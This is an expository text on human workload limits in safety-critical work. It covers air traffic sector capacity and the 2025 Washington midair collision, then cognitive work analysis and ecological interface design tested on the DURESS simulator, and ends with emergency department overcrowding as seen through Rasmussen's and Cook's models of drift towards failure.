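They can split the sector between two controllers, but how much this helps depends on where the new boundary runs. If it cuts across the route, every flight spends 3 minutes in each half, so the old table gives each half a MAP of 5 and the total is still 10. If it separates high-altitude traffic from low-altitude traffic, each flight stays in one layer for the full 6 minutes, so each layer gets a MAP of 10 and the total doubles. The table exaggerates the difference, because half a crossing involves less work than a whole one, but each extra boundary a flight crosses does add a handover.

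A second controller can instead join the first at the same sector and take over the telephone calls and flight data. Together they can handle less than twice the traffic, because only one of them can talk to the pilots at a time.

Managers can also spread the aircraft out. A restriction of 20 miles in trail means each aircraft on a route must stay at least 20 nautical miles behind the one in front. At 480 knots, that allows at most one aircraft every two and a half minutes, or 24 an hour. Controllers upstream have to create those gaps by slowing or turning aircraft, so the restriction moves some of the work to them.

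Holding flights at the departure gate keeps controllers from having to manage a queue in the air. Suppose an airport can accept 30 arrivals an hour, and airlines schedule 40 between 5 and 6 pm and 25 an hour after that. At 6 pm ten flights are waiting to land, and the backlog takes until 8 pm to clear. The delays total 15 hours across 90 flights, an average of 10 minutes each. Passengers lose the same time wherever they wait, but waiting in the air uses more fuel and gives controllers up to ten more aircraft to watch. The main drawback of holding flights at the gate is that managers must decide early, so flights are delayed unnecessarily if a forecast storm misses the airport.

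### Cheaper methods under load

Sperandio's *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load* (1978) draws on his studies of French controllers to argue that the effort each aircraft takes changes with the traffic. A fixed limit on the number of aircraft assumes that this effort stays about the same. Some ways of doing a task take less effort than others, and controllers use them more as demand rises. They also relax standards they had set for themselves. For example, a controller can work out a direct path for each of three arrivals from its speed and type, but with ten it is easier to send them all along one standard route at one speed. This takes the aircraft longer but requires much less thought from the controller. Switching methods delays overload and makes its onset more gradual.

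Suppose the detailed method takes 60 seconds of a controller's time per aircraft and the standard route takes 30. At 50 aircraft an hour, a controller using the detailed method is busy 83 percent of the time. At 80 an hour, the detailed method is impossible, but a controller using the standard route is busy only 67 percent of the time. The controller with 50 aircraft can still switch to a quicker method, and the one with 80 may not be able to, yet a manager who measured only how busy they were would conclude that the one with 80 had more to spare. If the authority sets a sector's capacity by watching what controllers manage on a busy day, it may be including the reserve they would need in an emergency.

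Who bears the burden of a less demanding method also matters. A standard route makes airlines use more fuel and time. In Hollnagel's example, controllers at Langen saved time by dropping confirmations from their clearances, which removed a check. Sperandio suggested that observers could treat a change of method as an indirect measure of load, and a supervisor could use it to decide when to split a position.

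### Hollnagel's contextual control model

In the 1990s Hollnagel described what happens to a person's control over a situation as time runs short. In his contextual control model, people in strategic control look well ahead and weigh goals beyond the task in hand. A controller might reorder arrivals ten minutes out to leave room for departures. In tactical control they follow known procedures and plan only a little way ahead. In opportunistic control they choose the next action from whatever stands out, such as the pilot who has just called. In scrambled control they choose actions almost at random, as in panic.

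Available time is the main factor that moves a person from one mode to another, although the number of goals and the success of the last action also matter. Before each new event, the person has to assess the situation, choose an action and carry it out. If this takes 40 seconds and events come once a minute, 20 seconds are left for looking ahead. If events come every 30 seconds, the person first stops looking ahead and then rushes the assessment. Actions chosen after a hurried assessment are more likely to have unexpected results, which take time to understand. A person who starts to lose control therefore tends to lose more of it, although a few quiet minutes can reverse the process.

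Stanton, in *Testing Hollnagels Contextual Control Model*, put teams in charge of a simulated energy distribution system. Observers could reliably sort the teams' behaviour into the model's four control modes, and teams moved through the modes in order. The experiment supports the model as a description but does not help in setting a MAP, because the model does not specify how many aircraft would move a given controller from tactical to opportunistic control.

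### The collision near Washington National Airport

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet, flight 5342, collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. One controller in the tower was handling both the airport's planes and the helicopters that follow the Potomac River past it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), lists the workload of that combined position among several causes.

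About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. They replied that they had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it themselves, and he agreed. Under this procedure, called visual separation, the pilots keep clear by sight, and the minimum distance of 1.5 miles or 500 feet no longer applies. It takes a controller only a few seconds to hand over the job of keeping two aircraft apart this way. But a former manager said the tower relied on visual separation by pilots "99% of the time", so a supervisor could not have taken its use as a sign of rising load.

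Traffic then grew, and ninety seconds before the collision the controller was handling 12 aircraft, 5 of them helicopters. Radio transmissions between him and the aircraft rose from about 4.5 a minute to 7.7 a minute in the last three minutes. He spent 72 of the last 120 seconds speaking or listening, which left an average of 4 seconds of radio silence for each aircraft. He had meant to warn the jet's crew about the helicopter but never got back to it.

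In the DCA midair collision, a conflict alert sounded about 20 seconds before impact. Within two seconds the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, and then told them to pass behind it. The rules called for a safety alert giving the other aircraft's position and an instruction to turn or climb. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), which gives Congress the board's analysis, attributes the controller's decision to ask instead to time pressure, because the question took less thought than a full alert. It also cites an experiment in which expert tower controllers' average times to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds.

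Going from one caller to the next and picking the quickest response looks like opportunistic control in Hollnagel's model. The NTSB does not use that model, though, and a radio recording can't show how far ahead the controller was planning.

#### Combined positions

Under the tower's procedures, the helicopter position should normally be separate until 9:30 pm on weekdays, but the supervisor could combine it with the position that handles planes. On the day of the accident, a Wednesday, it was separate for only about 1 hour and 20 minutes. The NTSB concluded that the positions should have been separate at the time of the collision. A separate helicopter controller would have handled 5 aircraft, leaving 7 planes to the other controller. The board found only that the helicopter crew "might" then have received a more timely and effective warning.

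There was no set number of aircraft at which the combined position would be split. The controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes earlier, with about 10 aircraft, and thought about asking for help, but then a helicopter left. He said he would have asked if two more had arrived. The supervisor, who had been supervising for more than two hours without a break, recalled "one helicopter at a time", but the recordings show three to five on frequency. Some controllers also reasonably preferred the combined position in light traffic because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague.

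#### Traffic volume

The airport had a declared limit of 36 arrivals an hour in good weather when planes landed on runway 1. At that rate, planes land 100 seconds apart, and a plane at 130 knots covers 3.6 miles in that time. Tower controllers wanted at least 4 miles between arrivals on the same runway so that they could fit departures in between. They could reach 36 only by accepting closer spacing or by sending some arrivals to another runway, and they did both. In the half hour before the accident, 9 of 16 arrivals were less than 4 miles behind the one in front. The controller had also asked flight 5342 to switch to runway 33, where the approach crossed the helicopter route.

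In May 2023, the FAA facility that feeds traffic to the airport asked for the arrival limit to be lowered to 32 an hour. At 130 knots, 32 arrivals an hour would be about 4.1 miles apart. The tower's operations manager told investigators that district managers called the request "too political". A limit of 32 would still have covered only part of the controller's work, because it did not count helicopters.

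#### Warning data

The collision risk was on record. Pilots and others had filed 33 reports of close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport from 1988 to 2024, or about one a year. In March 2025 the NTSB reported that position data showed 85 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, about one every two weeks, on which a plane and a helicopter came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) faulted the FAA for not analysing such data properly and for not acting on concerns that its own local controllers had raised.

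#### The other causes

The NTSB's probable cause begins with the FAA's placement of the helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and its failure to review the route. It also includes the air traffic system's reliance on visual separation and the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet. The Army had not made sure that pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be, and the helicopter was at about 278 feet on a stretch of route with a 200-foot ceiling. Radio problems also kept the crew from hearing parts of two warnings. They missed the word "circling" in the first, which would have told them the jet was about to turn, and "pass behind that" in the last, because someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch and blocked the transmission.

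A second controller might have prevented this collision, but helicopters would still have passed under the approach to runway 33. The FAA removed that stretch of the route from its charts in March 2025, and barred use of the runway during the few helicopter operations it still allowed nearby. These changes address the hazard itself and require very little of a controller's attention.

### Whether declared limits hold

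One objection to controlling traffic by declared capacity is that the limit gives way when it becomes expensive. Airlines want more flights, and once a controller has coped with 11 aircraft, a limit of 10 looks cautious. This is one form of a general pressure that pushes work towards its safety limit. The MAP is also only a trigger. The FAA's order describes it as a warning that a sector's "efficiency may be degraded", and does not forbid traffic above it. At Washington, airlines bunched their flights into the busiest part of each two-hour block, and the tower's operations manager said staff would "just make it work". Software to smooth the flow of arrivals had been installed at the facility that feeds the airport, but was left switched off for 10 to 12 years, partly for lack of money. The FAA brought it into partial use in October 2025.

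Staff shortages add to the pressure. At the time of the collision, the Washington tower was authorised to have 28 fully certified controllers and had 25 available for shifts. By 5 January 2026, it was authorised to have 30 but had only 20 available, with 3 supervisors instead of 8. At some smaller airports, private companies run the towers with FAA funding. AVweb's *FAA Makes Contract Tower Hiring Path Permanent* reports that these towers were also short of controllers in 2026, by 18 percent.

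The NTSB found that the tower had enough people on duty that night to separate the two jobs, and three certified controllers were on a break, so a staff shortage does not explain why the jobs were combined. More staff would not have helped unless somebody had decided to use them. Years of short staffing may have made combining the jobs a habit, but the NTSB made no such finding.

Authorities can also cut traffic to match their staff. In November 2025, when controllers were working without pay during a government shutdown and absences rose, the FAA ordered airlines to reduce flights at 40 busy airports. In February 2025 it had cut Washington's limit from 36 arrivals an hour to 30, below the limit it had refused to set in 2023. These examples show that the method still works when somebody is willing to impose the delay, though the Washington cut is weaker evidence because the FAA made it only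 after 67 people had died.

A better reply to the objection is that a written limit at least shows when people are exceeding it. The airport had a declared rate of 32 arrivals, so the 36 arrivals in the 2023 request could be compared with it. Much less was recorded about the combined position. In 2023 the tower stopped requiring supervisors to log when they combined the positions, and in 2024 it stopped requiring them to log why, so investigators could not establish why the positions were combined that afternoon. The NTSB has asked the FAA to make supervisors record the reason whenever they combine another position with the one that handles arrivals and departures.

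## Cognitive work analysis, tested on a simulated water plant

Traffic managers can hold aircraft at the gate, but the crew of a power station usually has to deal with a fault as fast as it develops. Cognitive work analysis (CWA) aims to help the crew understand the fault sooner. Analysts map the constraints people must act within, such as physical laws and equipment limits, and leave operators free to choose any action within them. The best-known product of CWA is the ecological interface, a display that shows a system's constraints directly so that operators can see when a fault has broken one. Researchers have tested many of these ideas on DURESS (DUal REservoir System Simulation), which simulates a small plant that heats water.

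### Why procedures run out

The engineer Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark developed cognitive work analysis. In the early 1960s the group studied the reliability of reactor equipment. Naikar (2012), in *Cognitive Work Analysis*, recounts that accidents continued even with extremely reliable hardware, so the group reviewed 29 nuclear cases and 100 from air transport. Human error accounted for about three-quarters of them, and the errors arose when people faced situations that designers had not foreseen. The group judged that in nearly every case the workers could have coped if they had known the actual state of the system. Although this is easier to judge in hindsight, the group concluded from it that operators need enough information to work out their own response.

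*Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) divides events into three classes. Operators handle familiar events through practice. For unfamiliar events that designers anticipated, designers can supply procedures or automatic controls. When an event is unfamiliar and designers did not anticipate it, operators have to improvise. No plant can avoid such events entirely, because the accidents it is built to withstand are only a sample of what could happen. The usual way of choosing what to display, which is to pick a set of accidents and provide the information needed to diagnose each, fails for the same reason. The display may lack what an operator needs for any other accident.

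Their alternative starts from normal operation. In a working plant, certain relations between measurements hold because of physics and the plant's design. For example, water that enters a tank must either leave it or raise the level. A fault breaks at least one of these relations, so an operator who can see them may notice a fault that nobody predicted.

The argument against procedures has limits. After Three Mile Island, nuclear plants adopted symptom-based procedures, which crews can follow without first diagnosing the fault. These procedures therefore cover some accidents that nobody listed in advance. But they still work only if the prescribed response suits the fault, and the crew needs some way to check that the response is working.

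### The work domain

Kim Vicente, an engineer who had worked with Rasmussen, set out the framework in his 1999 book *Cognitive Work Analysis*. It has five phases, each concerned with a different kind of constraint. The first, work domain analysis, describes what people are controlling without reference to any particular task or event.

In DURESS, two pumps draw cold water at 10°C, and valves let either pump feed either of two tanks. Each tank has its own heater and outlet. The operator has to deliver the flow demanded from each tank while keeping one at 40°C and the other at 20°C. Analysts describe such a plant with an abstraction hierarchy, a set of descriptions of the same system that runs from its purpose down to its physical parts. Vicente and Rasmussen use five levels for process plants:

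| Level | What it describes | In DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the plant is for | Deliver both flows, at 40°C and 20°C |
| Abstract function | Flows and stores governed by physical laws | Mass and energy entering, held in and leaving each tank |
| Generalised function | The basic processes | Pumping, storing and heating water |
| Physical function | The equipment and its connections | Settings and capacities of the pumps, valves and heaters |
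| Physical form | Appearance and location | Where each part is and what it looks like |

Each level is the reason for the one below it and the means to the one above. A valve lets water into a tank, the water maintains the tank's mass balance, and the balance lets the plant meet demand. DURESS exists only as software, so its lowest level contains little. In a real plant, that level might include a valve's location behind a hot pipe.

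Rasmussen based this structure on how people look for faults. He and a colleague asked six technicians to talk aloud while they repaired electronic instruments, and analysed 30 cases in detail. The technicians' attention kept moving between a device's purpose and its physical parts, and between the whole device and single components. Six people are a small sample for a general theory, though Rasmussen found similar patterns at a conventional power plant and in other researchers' work.

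#### The two balances

The second level, abstract function, is where the physical laws come in. For one tank, let M be the mass of water, F the inflow, D the outflow, T₀ the supply temperature, T the tank temperature and Q the heater's power. Let c be the energy that warms one kilogram of water by one degree, about 4.18 kilojoules. If the walls lose no heat, then:

dM/dt = F − D

dE/dt = cFT₀ + Q − cDT

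The first equation gives the rate at which the mass of water changes, and the second does the same for the stored energy, E = cMT (measured from 0°C). When level and temperature are steady, they reduce to Q = cD(T − T₀). For a tank that delivers 5 kilograms a second at 40°C, the heater must therefore supply 4.18 × 5 × 30 = 627 kilowatts.

Suppose the heater stays set at 627 kilowatts and one of three faults occurs. In the first, the tank leaks 1 kilogram a second and the operator raises the inflow to hold the level. Once conditions settle, the readings are:

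| Fault | Inflow reading (kg/s) | Outflow reading (kg/s) | Temperature | Water missing (kg/s) | Energy missing (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak, with inflow raised | 6 | 5 | 35°C | 1 | 146 |
| Heater gives a sixth less than its setting | 5 | 5 | 35°C | 0 | 105 |
| Inflow meter reads 1 kg/s too high | 6 | 5 | 40°C | 1 | 42 |

The level is steady in all three cases. An operator cannot tell the leak from the weak heater by temperature alone, or from the faulty meter by the flow readings. The two balances together distinguish all three faults, even if nobody anticipated them. But an operator with a conventional display would have to calculate the balances, possibly during an alarm flood.

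### Tasks, strategies and who does what

The second phase, control task analysis, identifies what people have to do. In DURESS, operators start the plant, adjust it to new demands, shut it down and deal with faults. Analysts lay out each task on a decision ladder, a diagram that runs from noticing that something needs attention, through identifying the state of the plant and weighing goals, to planning and acting. Experienced operators skip steps. Someone who recognises a low tank can open a valve without considering the plant's purpose, so the display should support both this shortcut and the full sequence.

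Strategies analysis, the third phase, covers the different ways of doing the same task. One DURESS pump can supply both tanks if the total demand is within its capacity, which leaves the other pump in reserve. If each pump supplies its own tank, a change to one flow is less likely to upset the other. Sperandio studied the same kind of choice in controllers, who changed methods as traffic rose.

Analysts also consider strategies that people avoid. The Risø technicians could have found faults by imagining a cause, working out what readings it would produce and comparing these with the actual ones. Naikar notes that they did not favour this method because it took so much effort. A display that automates part of the reasoning could make the method practical.

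The fourth phase, social organisation and cooperation analysis, covers how people and automation divide the work. One person runs DURESS, but two could share it, with one controlling the water and the other the heaters. They would have to talk constantly, because each extra kilogram of water per second into the hot tank requires another 125 kilowatts of heat. Giving each person a tank would reduce this coordination, though they would still share the pumps. Analysts compare these arrangements by how much communication they require, how evenly they divide the work and whether each person has the necessary skills and information.

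### Skills, rules and knowledge

The fifth phase, worker competencies analysis, covers workers' abilities and limits. Rasmussen distinguished three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and largely automatic, such as steering a car. Rule-based behaviour is a known response to a familiar cue, such as stopping at a red light. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of the situation, such as estimating the travel time to an unfamiliar town from the distance and the traffic.

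A DURESS operator relies on skill to nudge a valve until the water level stops moving, and on a rule to turn up the heater when the tank is cold. If the tank stays cold with the heater turned up and no other rule fits, the operator has to reason about where the energy is going, which is slow and takes effort.

An ecological interface lets operators rely on skill and rules as much as possible and supports reasoning when they need it. It follows three principles. Operators should be able to act directly on the objects they see on the screen. Each important constraint should have its own visible cue. The display should preserve the structure of the abstraction hierarchy, so that operators can trace a problem from purpose to equipment without having to remember the hierarchy.

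Vicente organised the DURESS display around the mass and energy balances, as *What does an ecological interface look like* (2018) explains. Each tank has a bar for inflow above it and a bar for outflow below, and a line joins their ends. The line is vertical when the flows are equal and leans when they differ, which means the level should be changing. If the line is vertical but the level is falling, water is escaping, and the operator can see this without subtracting one flow from the other. The same approach has produced very different displays for other systems, including one that shows pilots their aircraft's potential and kinetic energy.

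Conventional control rooms tend to give each sensor its own indicator. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, illustrate the problem with this design by imagining someone who uses two robotic arms to tie a shoe they cannot see. Fifteen meters show the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. The meters provide plenty of data, but the person would have trouble even noticing a broken lace.

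### Six months on DURESS

*Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, which reports an early DURESS experiment, found no earlier study comparing a display based on an abstraction hierarchy with any other kind. The most thorough comparison came later, when Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente had six students run an updated version of the simulation almost daily for six months. Three used an ecological display and three used one based on a piping and instrumentation diagram, the standard engineering drawing of a plant's equipment. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes how the students started up, adjusted and shut down the plant and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. At the end, the two groups swapped displays.

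On normal trials, the two groups took about the same time on average, but times varied more in the group with the conventional display. Even after months of practice, its members occasionally took about twice as long as usual. When there is a deadline, those slow trials matter more than the average time.

On fault trials, the group with the ecological display did better overall, especially at diagnosis, but individuals differed widely. The researchers later concluded that the display helped people who thought about its feedback. People who didn't think about the feedback tended to learn little and perform poorly with either display. An organisation that installs ecological displays may therefore still have to teach operators to reason with them.

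With three people in each group, an unusually able student could account for much of the difference. Even if the displays made no difference, the three students with the ecological display would take the top three places by chance one time in 20. Running hundreds of trials per person makes each student's results more reliable but doesn't make the groups larger. Borst, Visser and colleagues describe the findings as encouraging, though they note that the participants were students and that the studies reported several limitations.

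The ecological display also added flows and balances to the equipment settings, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the graphics from the effect of the extra data. Naikar cites two later studies that presented both versions as plain text and numbers, and people still performed better with the ecological content. Other experiments found that performance improved as designers added information from higher levels of the hierarchy. Both results suggest that much of the benefit comes from the content. If so, even a plant with basic screens could gain from calculating and showing the balances.

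### Tests with professional operators

Jamieson (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, tested the approach on an industrial simulator. He designed one ecological display from work domain analysis alone and another that added information about the operators' tasks. Professional operators used the new displays to detect, diagnose and respond to several kinds of process event, and finished faster than colleagues using the existing displays. Adding task information makes sense because an operator who has correctly diagnosed a fault may still need a reminder of what to do next.

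A Canadian-Norwegian team ran an experiment on displays for nuclear plants at the Halden laboratory in Norway. Lau and Jamieson, who designed the display for the condenser (which turns exhaust steam back into water), wrote that evidence from industrial settings was "in short supply". The displays applied the same balances as in DURESS to a 1,200-megawatt reactor. For example, they compared the heat lost by the steam with the heat gained by the seawater that cools it.

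For *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (2008), Lau, Jamieson and colleagues recruited six licensed crews from a plant identical to the simulated one. Each crew worked with three displays: a computer version of the plant's old wall panels, an improved version with some added graphics, and the ecological display. With each display, the crew faced one event that the procedures covered and one that they did not. An expert scored how closely the turbine operator's actions matched a solution prepared in advance. The analysis separated the minutes before the first alarm from the 30 to 40 minutes that followed, and adjusted for workload.

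The ecological display gave a clear advantage only for monitoring before the first alarm in events the procedures did not cover. After the alarm, the three displays did about equally well, although the theory had predicted that the ecological display would also help with problem-solving at that stage. A companion analysis led by Catherine Burns examined how well crews knew what the plant was doing and also found a benefit in the unanticipated events. Both analyses used the same six crews, so the second is not an independent confirmation.

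An advantage before the first alarm matters because a crew that notices trouble early has more time to deal with it. But Lau and colleagues scored performance in points and did not measure time, so their result cannot be added to a safety margin. The key comparison also used only six scores for each display. The ecological displays may have been at a disadvantage, however, because the crews already knew panels like the traditional ones and had about seven hours of training for the experiment.

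### Designing a crew

Naikar and her colleagues at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation used work analysis to design a crew for an airborne early-warning aircraft, which tracks other aircraft by radar and directs fighters. The aircraft did not exist yet, so they could not watch anyone do the job or write out every task. They could still analyse what the aircraft was for, what its equipment would allow and how a crew might divide the work.

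One version of their design has a crew of seven. A mission commander leads, and each of the other six can handle general surveillance and at least one other role, such as controlling fighters or managing sensors. A deputy can take administrative duties off the commander when necessary. At other times the deputy can take over another role or serve as a spare crew member so that colleagues can rest.

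Queueing theory shows why this flexibility helps. Suppose two specialists can each handle 12 cases an hour and each receives 10. Cases wait 25 minutes on average. If either specialist can take any case just as quickly, the mean wait falls to about 11 minutes with no extra staff. Each person still works 50 minutes in every hour, and the crew still falls behind if total arrivals exceed 24 an hour, however it divides the work.

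The Royal Australian Air Force adopted the design, and the defence department changed the aircraft's specifications to suit it. The changes cost the government nothing because it had not yet signed a contract. However, nobody tested the design against an alternative, and Naikar acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence that it led to an effective crew. She judged the project by whether it influenced practice and contributed something that standard methods could not. Meeting those criteria shows that the client found the analysis useful, but not that the crew can handle more work.

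### The effect on tempo

When operators face a deadline, CWA helps mainly by speeding up diagnosis. In the cooling fault example, the crew dealt with the fault two minutes before damage. A display that halved the time needed to understand the fault would raise that margin to four minutes. If the fault left only three minutes before damage, the crew would be late even with an immediate diagnosis, because the other steps take four minutes.

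The framework was developed mainly for slow systems. Vicente and Rasmussen describe complex plants as having long time constants, which means the plants respond slowly and operators must wait to see the effect of an action. Time saved on reasoning is valuable in such a plant, but an ecological interface cannot slow a failure that is over in seconds.

Cognitive work analysis can help operators handle a high volume of cases by reducing the time each case takes or spreading the cases across a crew. It doesn't provide a cap on volume like the limit on aircraft in an air traffic sector. Analysts may find that a position will receive more work than one person can handle, but somebody still has to turn work away, add staff or automate part of the job.

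### Cost, adoption and evidence

Naikar describes CWA as difficult to learn and difficult to do well. An analyst has to understand both the physics of a plant and how its operators think, and two competent analysts may draw different models of the same system. Naikar first wrote her guidelines as a series of steps, but replaced them with questions for analysts to revisit in any order, because experienced analysts do not work in a fixed sequence. Without fixed steps, though, it is harder for an engineering manager to estimate how long the work will take.

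Supporters reply that a model of the work domain does not depend on a particular accident or procedure, so the same model can inform displays, training and crew design. The Australian project also shows that analysis is cheapest before a contract fixes the design. The argument is weaker for an existing plant, where calculating the balances may require new sensors and operators would have to retrain.

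Sensors are also a technical weakness. The faulty flow meter in the DURESS example makes water appear to be missing from a tank that is not leaking, and an ecological interface would display this false loss clearly. An operator could work out from the temperature that the meter is wrong, but might not stop to do so. Designers can add a second meter or mark uncertain readings, and researchers have studied how well the displays work with noisy and failed sensors. Naikar still listed the problem as unresolved.

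Industry had been slow to adopt the displays when Naikar reviewed the field in 2011. She found a few cases but no significant transfer from research into practice, and Lau and colleagues said much the same of nuclear power. Adoption could be slow even if the method works, because control rooms last for decades and a plant that changes its displays must satisfy its regulator. But because adoption has been slow, nearly all the evidence comes from simulations in which participants expect something to go wrong.

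Naikar's main reply to critics is that ecological displays have had far more controlled testing than most approaches to interface design. She lists positive results from ten lines of research, half of them in process control and the rest in fields such as medicine, aviation and military command. Across these experiments, the displays generally helped with complex or unusual tasks and did no harm on routine ones. But she chose the studies as representative examples, so her list cannot show how often the approach has failed. Outside process control, she cites only one or two experiments per field.

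### Work governed by intentions

Conservation of mass holds in DURESS regardless of what people think, but many other kinds of work depend mainly on policies, priorities and other people's decisions. *The Ecological Approach to Interface Design in Intentional Domains* (Wong, 1997) deals with this kind of work. Wong's research included ambulance dispatch.

Suppose a dispatcher has four ambulances for three districts and a policy of keeping at least one in each. The first emergency call takes the spare ambulance, and the second leaves a district uncovered. A display could highlight the uncovered district, much as the DURESS display reveals a leak. But water that disappears from a tank always indicates a fault in the plant or its instruments, whereas the dispatcher may have been right to send the ambulance. The dispatcher therefore still has to judge whether the breach of policy matters.

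Naikar redefined the work domain partly to cover such cases. Vicente had defined it as the system being controlled, which fits a tank better than a hospital. Naikar defined it as the physical, social or cultural environment that constrains people's actions. This lets analysts include laws, budgets and professional duties, but they have to learn about these from documents and interviews, and the people they interview may disagree.

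Naikar reproduces a hospital model by Rasmussen and his colleagues, which has separate areas for curing patients, caring for them and running the institution. At the level where DURESS has balances of mass and energy, the hospital model has the cost of treatments, patients' suffering, the value of research and the load on staff. These have no common unit, and no law fixes their total. A doctor and a manager can look at the same figures and disagree about whether the hospital is working properly, and managers can change the priorities after the designers have finished the display.

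## Emergency departments: resilience engineering and working past capacity

A hospital emergency department has little control over how many patients arrive, and it can't move an admitted patient out until a ward has a free bed. Patients can therefore build up until staff are working well past planned capacity. Resilience engineering studies how people keep a system running in these conditions and what designers can do to help. One of its best-known cases is an evening when the staff of a large American emergency department lost track of which patients they had.

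### An evening in "free fall"

The emergency physicians Robert Wears and Shawna Perry first described the case with colleagues in 2006, and Nemeth, Wears and colleagues retold it two years later in *Minding the Gaps*. One of the department's five units held only boarders, patients whom the hospital had admitted but had no ward bed for. The evening shift began at 15:00 with 43 boarders. Twenty-eight filled the boarding unit, and the other 15 were in the acute care areas and the hallway. Boarders on ventilators occupied all four critical care bays in the acute care unit.

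A critically ill patient came in by ambulance as the shift-change rounds began. Five more followed over the next four hours, and they needed ventilators and other intensive treatment. Patients with serious but less critical problems, such as chest pain that suggested a heart attack, also kept arriving.

The department had already given up keeping boarders apart from emergency patients. During the evening, patients filled every treatment space and every spot that could hold a stretcher. Then the stretchers ran out, and staff put new patients in chairs near the nursing station. Each new critical patient needed a space with the right equipment, so staff had to move whoever was in it through a crowd at very short notice. They stopped treating anyone whose illness was not life-threatening. By then they no longer knew how many patients they had or what was wrong with them, a state they later called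 "free fall".

The crisis lasted until about 22:00. By then the staff again knew which patients were there and where they were, and had at least a vague idea of each patient's problem. The account doesn't report how many patients arrived later, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the staff's efforts and how much from a drop in arrivals.

Nemeth and colleagues know of no adverse events from that evening. This is weak evidence that nobody came to harm, because the effect of a delay may appear only days later on a ward, where the emergency staff would not see it. Simon Jones and colleagues studied more than 5 million emergency admissions in England and in 2022 estimated one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose move to a ward bed was delayed beyond 6 to 8 hours after arrival. If that figure applied to all 43 boarders, there would be about one extra death for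 every two such evenings. The English study was observational, so some of the extra deaths may be due to how ill the delayed patients were.

### How work moves towards its limit

The department had first put boarders in the hallway several years earlier, as an emergency measure. By the evening of the free fall this was routine, so the staff could no longer use it as a reserve. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) offers a general explanation for this kind of change.

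In Rasmussen's model, work takes place within three boundaries. The organisation runs out of money if work crosses the first, and the workload is more than people will accept if it crosses the second. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, where accidents happen. Managers push work away from economic failure by making it cheaper, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do it. Both pressures move work towards the third boundary. Day-to-day variation, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, gives people many chances to discover which ways of saving money or effort seem to work.

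People may not notice how close they are to an accident, because a well-designed system has several layers of defence. If a nurse skips a repeat check of a patient's blood pressure, this does no visible harm as long as a doctor looks in soon afterwards. But if the doctor has also started to look in less often, the same omission becomes dangerous. Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where separate parts of a shipping company had each cut costs or saved time without seeing how their decisions combined.

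The model also implies that extra safety margin may not last. Rasmussen's examples are radar on ships and anti-lock brakes on cars, which people can use to travel faster in bad conditions. Safety then depends on how easily they can recover after crossing the boundary of safe operation, and a design that widens the margin but makes loss of control more sudden can leave them worse off. He thought the most promising approach was to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. Safety campaigns can also move people back from the boundary, but only while the campaigns continue.

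Hirschhorn's law of stretched systems describes how organisations tend to use the margin created by planned improvements for economic gain. A hospital that learns to discharge patients two hours earlier could keep the beds free for a surge, but it will probably schedule more operations. The law is more believable as a description of this tendency than in the version that says every system always operates at its capacity. That version is too strong, because many American emergency departments had room to spare in April 2020, when visits nationally fell 42 percent from a year earlier, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

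Rasmussen's evidence has a similar weakness. He drew on investigations of disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. To show that cost pressure causes the drift, researchers would also need to study organisations that faced the same pressure without having an accident.

### When the whole hospital is full

Richard Cook, an anaesthetist, worked with Rasmussen to apply the model to hospitals. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) takes its title from nuclear slang for a boiler that has filled completely with water. Steam cushions changes in pressure, so without it a small disturbance can have a large and sudden effect. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to avoid going solid when they cut back the pumps.

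Spare beds act as a buffer between hospital units. If intensive care is full, a patient can wait in the recovery room, so a delay in one unit has little effect on the others. When every unit is full, this buffer is gone and a delay in one unit can hold up another. Cook and Rasmussen describe a patient near the end of routine surgery who could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. One of the patients in recovery was waiting for an intensive care bed. The patient in that bed was well enough for an ordinary ward, but a man who was ready for discharge was still in the ward bed, waiting for a relative to drive him home.

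The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators paired each expected discharge with an operation due to end at about the same time, and senior managers became involved in decisions about individual beds. In another case, surgeons had got used to starting operations before an intensive care bed was free, assuming one would be by the end. A patient was already under anaesthetic when the expected bed fell through, and the team called off the operation.

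When a hospital is full, staff also have reasons to hide or hold beds. A unit may report that an empty bed is "being cleaned" to delay the next admission. A doctor may keep a patient in intensive care who is ready to move to the ward, to save the bed for someone who will need it after surgery. These tactics protect one unit's patients, but they keep the hospital full for longer and give managers a false count of free beds.

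Cook and Rasmussen add a fourth line to the model, the marginal boundary, which is the limit an organisation treats as acceptable. It should lie some distance inside the boundary of acceptable performance. Cook (2015), in *A brief look at Going Solid and the Dynamics of Safety*, calls crossing the marginal boundary an incident and crossing the outer boundary an accident. Only an accident shows for certain where the outer boundary is. If people repeatedly cross the marginal boundary and nothing bad happens, the organisation comes to accept the new position as normal.

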